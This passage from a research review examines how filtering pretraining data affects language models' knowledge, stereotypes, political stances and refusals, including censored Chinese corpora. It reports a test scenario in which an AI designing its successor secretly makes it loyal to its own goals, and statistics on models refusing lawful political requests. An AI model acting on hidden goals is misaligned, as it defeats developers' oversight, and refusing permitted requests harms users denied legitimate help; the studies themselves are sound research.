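| 100 billion tokens | Biomedical research questions | 57.4% | 57.0% |
| 100 billion tokens | Health and science claims | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | Biomedical research questions | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | Health and science claims | 44.5% | 46.9% |

The benefit appears mainly in the longer run, and even there it is modest. Adding documents on mathematics and science instead raised the score for health and science claims by 1.1 points. But the longer run is closer to how companies train models, so the shorter one may understate what the excluded sites contribute.

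In an older study on a larger scale, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two corpora. In one set of experiments, they left out one part of the Pile (a collection of 22 sources) at a time and tested the models on 27 sets of questions. The scores below are relative to the model trained on the whole Pile.

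| Source left out | Share of the Pile | Biomedical questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (medical research) | 15% | −5.8 | −1.2 |
| Common Crawl (general web) | 27% | −4.6 | −4.8 |
| Other academic text | 13% | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Books | 7% | 0.0 | −2.7 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Social text | 1% | +0.1 | +0.4 |

Leaving out the general web hurt biomedical answers almost as much as leaving out the medical papers. Longpre and colleagues suspect that the web covers so many subjects that a specialised source can't replace it. A developer who filters health pages from the web therefore can't assume that a licensed collection of journals will make up for them. The small or positive changes in the lower rows also show that removing a small source barely lowers the score on a broad benchmark, whatever that source contained.

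Longpre and colleagues thought that the best models generally need all the available sources. In later experiments, however, O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly a tenth of their documents and Fan and colleagues removed 8% of their tokens, with hardly any change in scores on general tests.

### Toxicity filters and text about minorities

The kind of text a filter removes can matter more than the amount. Longpre and colleagues tested toxicity and quality filters on a version of C4 without the blocklist. A toxicity filter that kept 76% of the data lowered the average question-answering score by 2.0 and the biomedical score by 3.3. A quality filter that kept 73% raised the same scores by 1.2 and 1.8. The researchers note that having less data may explain some of the harm from toxicity filtering, but the quality filter removed slightly more. Many of the questions had nothing to do with toxic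 language, so the toxicity filter must have removed other useful text, or a variety of language that helps models generally.

Two years earlier, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, had looked at who bears the cost. They did not filter pretraining data. They took a finished model, GPT-2, and made it less toxic by further training on harmless comments or by steering its output. They then measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is calculated from the same probabilities as the training loss:

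perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})).

A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity also rose disproportionately on tweets in African American English. Crowdworkers who compared continuations of tweets in the two dialects found that the detoxified models went off topic more often in African American English.

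Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the labelled comments that all their methods relied on. People often direct abuse at minorities, and annotators who don't know African American English may mistake the dialect for abuse. The labels therefore associate toxicity with the dialect and with the names of minority groups, and a model learns to avoid both. A sensitive-category classifier could similarly learn to associate the name of a religion with disclosures of personal faith.

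Stranisci and colleagues found that some current filters treat minorities unevenly, but they did not train any models. It is therefore uncertain how much of the effect in GPT-2 would appear in a new model pretrained on filtered text.

### Removing names

*KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean language tests and models, found a trade-off between removing personal information from the pretraining corpus and the quality of the model, so it replaced only 16 types of information that pattern-matching rules could detect. This protected the model's performance but would have left most diagnoses and beliefs in the text.

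Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went much further by replacing the names of people, organisations, places and other entities with numbered placeholders such as PERSON184. They left dates and numbers alone. A repeated name kept the same placeholder within a document but not across documents, so a model could follow a story without learning who it was about. They trained matched pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one model in each pair on the original text and the other on the anonymised version. The anonymising software missed an estimated 10 to 13% of the names.

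For a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training, the results were:

| Test | Original text | Anonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory (LAMA) | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| Facts from memory (SQuAD) | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| Questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD) | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| Common-sense questions | 43.1% | 48.3% |

The anonymised model could recall almost no facts but was better at using a text it was given. Cohen and colleagues wanted this, so that models would rely on evidence rather than memory.

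Recall collapsed partly because the researchers also anonymised the test questions. A question about Dante's birthplace, for example, would ask where a numbered person was born, which nobody could answer from memory. The researchers report that their main findings held when they varied the anonymisation at this stage, but the size of the drop is still a poor guide to what a privacy filter would do.

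They also did not test public figures separately. A sensitive-category filter would leave most names in the corpus but remove passages that connect a name with a trait. For a politician, that trait may be the most important thing to know, and Article 9 has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public. A filter that ignored this exception would probably have little effect on what a model knows about a prime minister, whose party appears in many thousands of documents. But a local councillor's party may appear in only a handful of documents, and the filter could remove them all.

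## Training experiments on stereotypes and opinions

Filtering training data can affect a model's attitudes as well as its factual knowledge. Deleting text about Muslims, for example, might weaken a stereotype the model would otherwise have learned. It might instead increase stereotyping of another group, such as Christians, or leave the model to learn about Muslims from whatever text remains. Experiments reasonably support the idea that deletion weakens stereotypes. The evidence that it increases stereotyping of other groups is weak, and the evidence on how a filtered model uses the remaining text is only indirect.

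### Wikipedia without a religion

Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, came closest to testing a filter for religion. They took the English Wikipedia of June 2023 and deleted every sentence that mentioned a chosen group, separately for women, men, Black people, white people, Christians and Muslims. They then trained two small models on the remaining text: TinyBERT (14 million parameters), which learns to fill in missing words, and GPT-2 (124 million), which learns to continue a text. They trained some models from scratch and others starting from versions that had already been pretrained.

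The team measured stereotyping with the *StereoSet* benchmark (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020). One of its test sentences is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the opposite) and "fish" (nonsense). The stereotype score is the percentage of sentences in which the model gives the stereotypical word a higher probability than its opposite. A score of 50 is neutral, and a score below 50 means the opposite more often gets the higher probability. A separate language score measures how often the model gives a meaningful word a higher probability than the nonsense word.

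Zheng and colleagues also tried two gentler ways of cleaning the text. One deleted only the sentences that a classifier flagged as stereotypes about the group. The other kept every sentence but swapped the groups, so a statement about one religion became a statement about another. The table shows the stereotype scores of the models pretrained from scratch on the full Wikipedia.

| Training text | TinyBERT: Muslims | TinyBERT: Christians | GPT-2: Muslims | GPT-2: Christians |
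|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.3 | 60.2 | 56.0 | 60.3 |
| No mention of Muslims | 57.1 | 61.4 | 53.9 | 56.8 |
| No mention of Christians | 64.3 | 48.1 | 57.8 | 54.3 |
| No flagged stereotypes about Muslims | 61.1 | 56.5 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| Religious groups swapped | 58.2 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 55.5 |

Deleting every mention of a religion moved its score closer to 50, the neutral value, in all 13 usable comparisons from the published tables. These cover both religions, both models, both kinds of training and two corpus sizes (all of Wikipedia or 5% of it). A fourteenth comparison is unusable because two columns that should differ are identical, probably through a copying error.

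Deleting a religion from the training text lowered TinyBERT's scores by 7 to 13 points, always more than deleting any of the other groups did, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The GPT-2 results are less convincing, because deleting the religion itself had the largest effect in only three of six comparisons. After GPT-2's original pretraining, further training on the filtered text lowered the scores by at most 1.3 points. The model had presumably already been trained on a good deal of text about both religions.

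Removing only the flagged stereotypes did much less. TinyBERT's score for Muslims fell to 61.1, but it fell to 60.9 when the team removed stereotypes about women instead, so removing the stereotypes about Muslims may not have caused the drop. Swapping the groups improved three of the four scores in the table but worsened GPT-2's score for Muslims. A sensitive-category filter would be more like deleting all mentions, because it would remove text about a trait regardless of the text's attitude.

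A model that chooses words at random scores 50, so a score near 50 doesn't necessarily mean that a model is fair. TinyBERT may have improved partly because it knew less about Muslims. Its language score for the whole benchmark barely changed (78.7 before, 78.2 after), but Zheng and colleagues did not publish language scores for each group.

The deletion was also much more thorough than a privacy filter would be, because it removed every sentence that mentioned Muslims, including general statements about history and belief. But Wikipedia contains hardly any first-person accounts of religious life, which a privacy filter would be most likely to remove from a web corpus. The experiment therefore can't show how a model would change if it lost believers' own writing and kept what others wrote about them.

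### Do stereotypes move to other groups?

Zheng and colleagues mainly conclude that cleaning text about one group often makes stereotyping of other groups worse. In one of their examples, TinyBERT's score for Christians rose from 60.2 to 61.4 after they deleted all mentions of Muslims. But nearly all the published scores for Christians differ by multiples of about 1.2 points, as they would if the score came from roughly 80 test sentences. If so, the rise amounts to the model changing its preference on one sentence.

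GPT-2's score for Christians fell by 3.5 points after the same deletion. Across the 13 comparisons, the score of the religion that remained in the text rose seven times, fell four times and stayed the same twice.

Some changes to the training text had large effects on scores for groups with no obvious connection to them. TinyBERT's score for Muslims fell by 4.9 points when the researchers deleted mentions of women. It fell by 7.8 points when they swapped references to Black and white people, a larger drop than when they deleted mentions of Muslims. The researchers regard such results as real but unpredictable side effects. They point out that swapping two racial groups should not change the proportion of stereotypes about anyone else.

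Ordinary variation between training runs could produce the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues used one random seed (the number that fixes a model's random starting point) throughout, so they could not tell a side effect from this variation. They acknowledge the limitation and say that their claims are about the direction of changes, not statistical significance. They also say that they compare models under matched conditions, but in a caption they describe the TinyBERT baseline as the version its developers released. If they used that version, some of the differences may come from retraining the model rather than from cleaning the text.

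The benchmarks are also noisy. Only 12 of StereoSet's 321 target terms concern religion, and its development set contains a quarter of the terms, so about three for religion. Nadeem and colleagues could not explain one of their own results. For the term "Muslim", their combination of several models scored 46.6, which means it picked the opposites of stereotypes slightly more often than the stereotypes, although the word "terrorist" appears in a fifth of the stereotypes for that term.

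Zheng and colleagues also tested TinyBERT on a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs. Its religion score was 46.7 at baseline, 47.6 when they removed mentions of Muslims, and 74.3 when they removed mentions of Black people. Because removing text about race raised the religion score by nearly 28 points, the score is a poor guide to what a religion filter does.

Zheng and colleagues made one check on a larger model. They trained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on Wikipedia without sentences about women:

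| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.7 | 66.3 |
| Men | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| Black people | 64.1 | 65.4 |
| White people | 67.7 | 65.1 |
| Christians | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Muslims | 59.5 | 55.5 |

The score for Muslims fell almost as much as the score for women. The researchers present the increases for Black people and Christians as side effects, but each was only 1.3 points. The check did not involve deleting a religion, and the released model had already learned from far more text than Wikipedia.

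The team also looked for a mechanism by tracing how strongly each word in a test sentence influenced the model's internal processing. Cleaning the text had little effect on this influence, even where the stereotype scores changed. Displacement therefore remains possible but unexplained. Settling the question would require several training runs per filter and a larger set of test sentences.

### Partisan text and political leanings

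Filtering out one kind of source increases the relative weight of the others. Research on political opinions gives some idea of how much that matters, though most studies have added text rather than removed it. In an early experiment, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) further trained two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news articles and Reddit posts. The researchers tested the models before and after this training with the 62 statements of the political compass test, which places respondents on an economic and a social scale from −10 to 10.

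The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, where lower numbers are more liberal, but most shifts were much smaller. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes. Political tests of this kind can be unreliable because a model may answer differently when the wording changes.

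Training RoBERTa on Reddit posts changed its social score by 1.60 points on average, while training it on news articles changed the score by only 0.64. A sensitive-category filter would probably remove more posts than articles, and the posts had the larger effect on social attitudes.

Feng and colleagues then turned the RoBERTa models into hate-speech detectors, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall accuracy hardly differed, but accuracy for particular targets did:

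| Further training | Hate speech against Muslims | Hate speech against Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.7 | 89.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.9 | 87.7 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 89.3 | 87.7 |

After training on right-leaning news, the detector was better at recognising abuse of Christians and worse at recognising abuse of Muslims. The Reddit models showed no difference for Christians. These gaps are small and would not show up in an overall accuracy figure, but they suggest that an imbalance in non-hateful training text can affect a model's decisions on a different task.

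Feng and colleagues did not recommend removing political opinions to solve the problem. In a summary of their work, they say that filtering opinions out would amount to censorship and exclude people from political participation, but that keeping them makes some unfairness unavoidable. Their objection to deliberately deleting opinions is reasonable, and a selective privacy filter could have a similar effect unintentionally.

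### The political balance of training corpora

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and had language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in pretraining data and up to 6.3 to 1 in post-training data. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could be larger.

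The researchers also measured stance, the position that a text or a model's answers show on a contested question. For eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, they counted the documents that supported a policy (S) and those that opposed it (O) and calculated

stance = (S − O) / (S + O).

The result ranges from −1 to 1. On this scale, the invented eight-point bias in the union corpus would be a drop from 0.16 to zero, so the filtered corpus would be balanced.

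The team tested the models' stances by giving them 239 statements from European voting advice websites in many wordings. The models' stances closely matched those in their corpora, with an average correlation of 0.88 across seven pairs. The correlation was already above 0.9 in the base version of OLMo 3, before post-training. Only Pythia, an older model that gave many invalid answers, showed no statistically significant correlation with its corpus, the Pile.

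We would expect this if models absorb the balance of opinion in their training text, but it doesn't prove that they do. Each correlation is based on only eight issues. The pretraining corpora were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably have matched another developer's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown what would happen if a developer changed the data.

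They did find that curation, which includes filtering, seems to affect the strength of a corpus's stance more than its direction. The corpora all generally leaned toward open foreign policy and against free-market economics, but the two least curated differed from the OLMo 3 corpora in how strongly they leaned. This may reassure developers somewhat, but these corpora had not been filtered for political opinions or religion, and such a filter could select text along political lines much more directly.

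The topics the researchers found suggest how this could happen. Distinctively right-leaning documents often dealt with Christianity, taxation, gun laws and abortion law, while distinctively left-leaning ones often dealt with the rights of racial and sexual minorities, housing and renewable energy. An imprecise filter for religion might therefore remove more right-leaning text, while an imprecise filter for ethnicity or sexual orientation might remove more left-leaning text. A filter for all the special categories could tilt the corpus either way, depending on its error rates for each category.

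### Removing discussion of AI

The largest experiment that removed one subject from the training data and then tested a model's values concerned artificial intelligence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about AI. A blocklist removed general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of documents in the main stage of pretraining, and the team repeated some of the remaining text to keep the amount of training equal.

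The models were then given thousands of scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option, before and after post-training. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was artificial documents about AI.

| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training |
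|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus examples of good AI behaviour | 9% | 9% |
| Unfiltered, plus examples of bad AI behaviour | 51% | 21% |

The figures after post-training come from tests in which the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Removing the subject reduced bad choices by 14 percentage points in the base model and by 6 points in the finished assistant, so post-training shrank the filter's effect by more than half. The filtered model also did better on scenarios drawn from textbooks, which the team had kept separate from the material used to create the artificial documents.

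This is a partial counterexample to O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. It also shows that adding text can change a model more than removing text does. The examples of good behaviour had a far larger effect than the blocklist, even though they made up a much smaller share of the corpus than the text it removed.

The experiment offers some evidence about what a model does when a subject is missing from its training data. Guessing would give 50% on the scenarios, so the filtered model's 31% can't come from guessing alone. It must have drawn on other text, perhaps about how people or fictional characters ought to behave. On personality questions, though, its answers moved closer to chance, which gave it worse scores than the unfiltered model on traits such as narcissism. The researchers think the filtered model had learned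 little about how an AI system should behave.

If a model relies on whatever sources remain after filtering, the examples of good behaviour should have more influence when there is no other text about AI. Tice and colleagues tested this by combining the examples with filtering. When the examples were spread throughout training, the filtered base model chose the bad option 4% of the time, compared with 9% for the unfiltered one. But when the examples came only at the very end, the unfiltered model did better, choosing the bad option 1% of the time, compared with 3% for the filtered one. The influence of the remaining sources therefore also depends on when in training the model reads them.

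Each model was trained only once, with one random seed, because a training run cost about $35,000. The margins of error cover only differences in prompt wording. AI also differs from the special categories in an important way, because a chatbot can apply what it has read about AI to itself but has no religion or union membership of its own. Removing text about Muslims might change how a chatbot describes them, but would not change its picture of itself in the same way.

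### Bad examples that make correction easier

In the AI discourse results, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour did worst before post-training, but it improved a great deal afterwards and ended up better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to target in post-training. Timing also mattered. When the team added the bad examples only in a late stage of pretraining, the finished model chose the bad option 42% of the time.

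In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly with toxic language. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and trained each version twice with different seeds. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

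| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. Without any correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but with each correction in the table it was less toxic. Training data with about 10% toxic text gave the best results overall, and larger amounts made steering less effective.

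Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's, so comparing them at the same strength is slightly unfair. But the 4chan model was still less toxic when the damage was about equal. Its toxicity score was 8.2 with medium steering, compared with 19.8 for the clean model with strong steering.

The researchers' explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts overlap. If v_i is the direction that represents concept i, scaled to length 1, they define its entanglement as

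max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

An entanglement value near 1 means that developers can hardly change one concept in the model without changing another. In a tiny artificial model, entanglement fell as the training data included more examples of a rare concept. The one-billion-parameter models could not be measured in exactly this way, but simple classifiers detected toxicity more easily in the activations of a model trained on 4chan data. Its developers could then suppress toxicity with less damage to the rest of the model's behavior.

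These are small models by current standards, and the versions with toxic text also trained on more text in total. Li and colleagues left traits other than toxicity for future work, but the same mechanism might apply to religious prejudice. A filter for religion would remove many examples of anti-Muslim and antisemitic abuse, along with replies objecting to it. The base model might then produce less prejudice, but its developers could find it harder to teach the model to recognise prejudice when a user expresses it.

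## Censored corpora as natural experiments

State censorship removes political and religious writing from a whole country's internet, subject by subject, over decades. No laboratory has filtered text on that scale, so models trained on what remains provide a natural experiment, a comparison set up by outside events rather than by researchers. Censors want to limit what people can read and how they can organise, whereas privacy laws such as the GDPR protect individuals from exposure. But both lead to the selective removal of text, and the reason for a deletion does not affect the training loss.

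Most of the research concerns China. Internet companies there must monitor and delete content on their platforms, and a regulator can fine or shut down those that don't, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). As a result, some subjects, such as protests, are largely absent from the Chinese text available for training.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

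*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared models trained on censored and uncensored text. The censored text came from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by the Chinese search company Baidu, and the uncensored text came from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the Chinese government blocks.

They examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers). Training adjusts the vectors so that words used in similar contexts point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between a word w and an adjective a is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

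cos(w, a) = (w · a) / (|w| |a|).

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To measure how favourable a word's associations are, researchers can average its similarity to a list of positive adjectives and subtract its average similarity to a list of negative ones. In an invented example, "election" averages 0.30 for positive adjectives and 0.22 for negative ones in one set of embeddings, but 0.24 and 0.29 in another, so its score is +0.08 in the first and −0.05 in the second.

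Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and Baidu Baike had different associations for democracy, freedom, equality, collective action, and people and events in Chinese history. For example, "democracy" was closer to positive words such as "stability" in the Wikipedia embeddings and closer to "chaos" in the Baidu Baike embeddings.

Yang and Roberts then used each set of embeddings to build a program that rated news headlines as positive or negative. The Wikipedia version gave higher scores to headlines that mentioned elections, freedom or democracy, while the Baidu version gave higher scores to those that mentioned surveillance, social control or the Communist Party. Each encyclopedia's slant carried over into the headline ratings, much as partisan pretraining changed the hate-speech detectors that Feng and colleagues built.

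These embeddings have no post-training, so the study isolates the effect of the corpus. But it can't separate the effect of deletion from that of having different contributors, and people who write for Baidu Baike may censor themselves or follow the official line. Citizen Lab's *Who's the Boss?* (2013), which matched thousands of Chinese Wikipedia articles with their counterparts on Baidu Baike and a second Chinese encyclopedia, warned that outright censorship is hard to identify on sites where users write most of the content. A passage may be missing because a censor deleted it, because nobody dared to write it, or because nobody was interested.

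### Text that governments add

Yang and Roberts later joined a larger team to study the text that governments add. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 189 million Chinese documents from CulturaX, an open training corpus, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Of the documents, 3.1 million, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would leave most of the state's text in the corpus.

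To test the effect on a model, the team took Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents:

- news articles scripted by the state
- state-controlled but unscripted news on similar topics
- general Chinese web text that did not match the state's articles

Every version then had the same post-training in English. Another language model compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model without the extra pretraining. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on general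 web text answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

This experiment separates the effect of training text from that of deliberate post-training better than any other study of state media described here. But Waight and colleagues added text without deleting any, and they added it at the end of pretraining, when it probably has more influence than earlier text. They present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

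They therefore also tested commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated to hide the language of the prompt. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% for other questions. The team extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where press freedom was low, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. Comparing languages within one model keeps the developer constant, but post-training may work differently in each language, so these tests don't fully isolate the effect of the corpus.

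*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) makes a narrower comparison between simplified Chinese characters, used in mainland China, and traditional ones, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The researchers put the same questions to seven American models in both scripts. Answers to the simplified prompts were more neutral, less opinionated and more similar to censored text, as judged partly by a classifier trained on Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers call this "censorship bias" and attribute it to training on censored text. Their test also can't rule out differences in post-training as a cause, and text from Taiwan differs from mainland text for many reasons besides censorship.

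Models became blander in simplified Chinese in Ahmed and colleagues' study, but more favourable to the government in Chinese in Waight and colleagues' study. Deleting text may make models less opinionated in general, while adding text may push their opinions in one direction, but neither study separated the two effects.

There are signs of similar influence outside China. *Pravda in the pipeline* (DFRLab, 2026) reports finding text from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the balance of models' answers about the war in Ukraine changes with the language of the question, in line with wider political divisions, but did not trace the differences to training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state media articles, should make it easier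 to look for such text in other corpora.

### Political answers from models built in China

Models from Chinese developers may combine a censored corpus with deliberate restrictions. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models declined between 10% and 60% of the questions, while none of the others declined more than 3%. The Chinese models also gave completely inaccurate answers more often (8% to 22%, compared with 6% to 10%). One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. A model might invent such an answer because its corpus contained little about Liu, or because later training discouraged the correct answer.

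To separate these explanations, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. If gaps in Chinese text were the whole cause, the Chinese models should have answered much more freely in English. They refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and other models. The difference between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. Deliberate restriction therefore probably accounts for much of the refusal, though the study is observational and can't measure how much.

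The English test is also confounded, because a Chinese developer can filter its English training text too. Pan and Xu quote a regulator's report that in 2025 the company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for web crawling. Its models may therefore have gaps both from censorship of the Chinese web and from the company's own choice of websites.

Comparing two models from one company gives stronger evidence about post-training. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. V3 censored only about 13% of them. Because the two models share their pretraining, most of the gap must come from later training or from how providers ran them. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since the researchers chose only prompts that R1 censored. Some censorship also happens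 outside the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tested models on factual claims critical of China, found that models from two Chinese labs had low compliance partly because the provider blocked responses.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these restrictions simply suppress one side of political disputes. It used requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, either expressing an opinion or organising people, on behalf of the government or against it. The table shows how often four Chinese models refused these requests in English.

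| Type of request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing an opinion | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organising other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help criticise it. Earlier research on Chinese social media, summarised by Liu and colleagues, found that human censors had a similar priority. They often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

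The setting of a request mattered even more. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China but only 24.0% of identical requests set in a foreign democracy. American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy, so the sensitivity isn't unique to Chinese developers. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether these patterns came from the training corpus, post-training or a guardrail.

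### What carries over to privacy filters

Censorship is therefore less one-sided than it first appears, which makes it somewhat more like a privacy filter that removes personal disclosures whatever opinion they express. But censors still treat criticism more harshly than praise, and the state adds favourable text of its own, whereas a privacy filter adds none. Censorship also changes what people dare to write, which a privacy filter run on a finished crawl does not.

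Because of these differences, the Chinese results are not evidence that a privacy filter would make a model more favourable to governments. They also can't be used to estimate the size of a privacy filter's effect, since the 80% figure measures what happened when researchers added scripted news. High refusal rates in Chinese models are even less relevant, because they probably result in large part from deliberate post-training and blocking by providers.

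Yang and Roberts' result doesn't depend on the censor's motives. The models they used to rate headlines acquired a political slant from the encyclopedias alone. If a privacy filter's errors left a corpus with an unbalanced account of a religion or a union, a model could pick up the imbalance in the same way. The evidence is better for politics than for religion, which Chinese censors also target but these studies examined much less.

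Waight and colleagues found that state text made up less than 2% of the Chinese documents but nearly a quarter of those on some political subjects. Similarly, a filter that removes 2% of a corpus might remove a quarter of its text about trade unions. A developer who checks only the overall removal rate would not notice.

The effects of training data also vary by language. In the Llama 2 experiment, the scripted news most affected answers in Chinese and had some effect on answers in languages that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese. A filter that makes more mistakes in Romanian than in English would probably do the most damage to answers in Romanian, and tests in English could miss that damage. However, European languages share an alphabet and many word fragments, so text in one might partly make up for gaps in another.

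A privacy filter could be more thorough than a censor in one respect. Chinese censors can't delete a protester's account of a protest from a website in Taiwan, so a crawler may still collect it. A filter that runs on the finished corpus checks every copy, whatever its source, and can remove them all if it classifies the account as revealing the protester's political opinions. The filter would be more likely to keep an analyst's article about the same protest, which a censor would try to suppress.

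The effects of state censorship and privacy filtering can also add up. Dissidents' accounts tend to reveal their political opinions, while much official news contains no private person's beliefs. Suppose state text makes up 24% of the documents on a political subject, and a privacy filter removes 30% of the other documents but none of the state's. The state's share would rise to 24 / (24 + 0.7 × 76), or 31%, even though the filter wasn't meant to favour anyone. A real filter might also remove some official news for naming politicians and their parties.

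## What deployed models decline to discuss

Assistants built outside China also leave some questions unanswered, and the reason can be just as hard to identify. An assistant may fail to answer a question about religion or health because it never learned the answer, because post-training taught it to decline, or because a guardrail blocked the output. Of these causes, only missing knowledge can come directly from a pretraining filter. Researchers therefore have to separate the causes before they can tell how a filter affects willingness to answer, which is how often a model gives a substantive answer rather than refusing, deflecting or hedging.

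### Telling the causes apart

A base model and the assistant built from it share the same pretraining, so if the base model can complete a sentence about who may receive Catholic communion but the assistant declines to answer, post-training or a guardrail must be the cause. If neither can answer, the model probably never learned the information. Researchers can also offer a fixed set of answers and check which one the model assigns the highest probability, even if it would refuse in open conversation. They can detect a guardrail by running the same model without the product's filters.

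| Test | Never learned | Trained to decline | Blocked by a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model continues a text on the subject | Wrong or vague | Correct | Correct |
| Assistant's probabilities for fixed answers | Near chance | Favour the correct answer | Favour the correct answer |
| Assistant answers an open question | Wrong, vague or "I don't know" | Declines or hedges | Stops or shows an error |
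| Same assistant without the guardrail | No change | No change | Answers |

These signs can mislead. Picking the right answer from four options is easier than producing it, so a model may pass the multiple-choice version and fail the open one even when nothing is suppressing its answer. Outsiders also can't run most of these tests on the leading commercial models because the developers don't release the base versions.

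Some refusals are reasonable reactions to a harmful request. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these from refusals that avoid politics. They wrote 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, then reduced each to a bland question asking whether the model could answer questions about the same topics. Refusing the bland question can hardly be a reaction to a harmful request. Most of the seven models still refused some of the time, though the test can't show which stage of development was responsible. The paper also distinguishes complete refusals from partial ones, in which a model distances itself from a request but still helps.

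### Survey questions that models refuse

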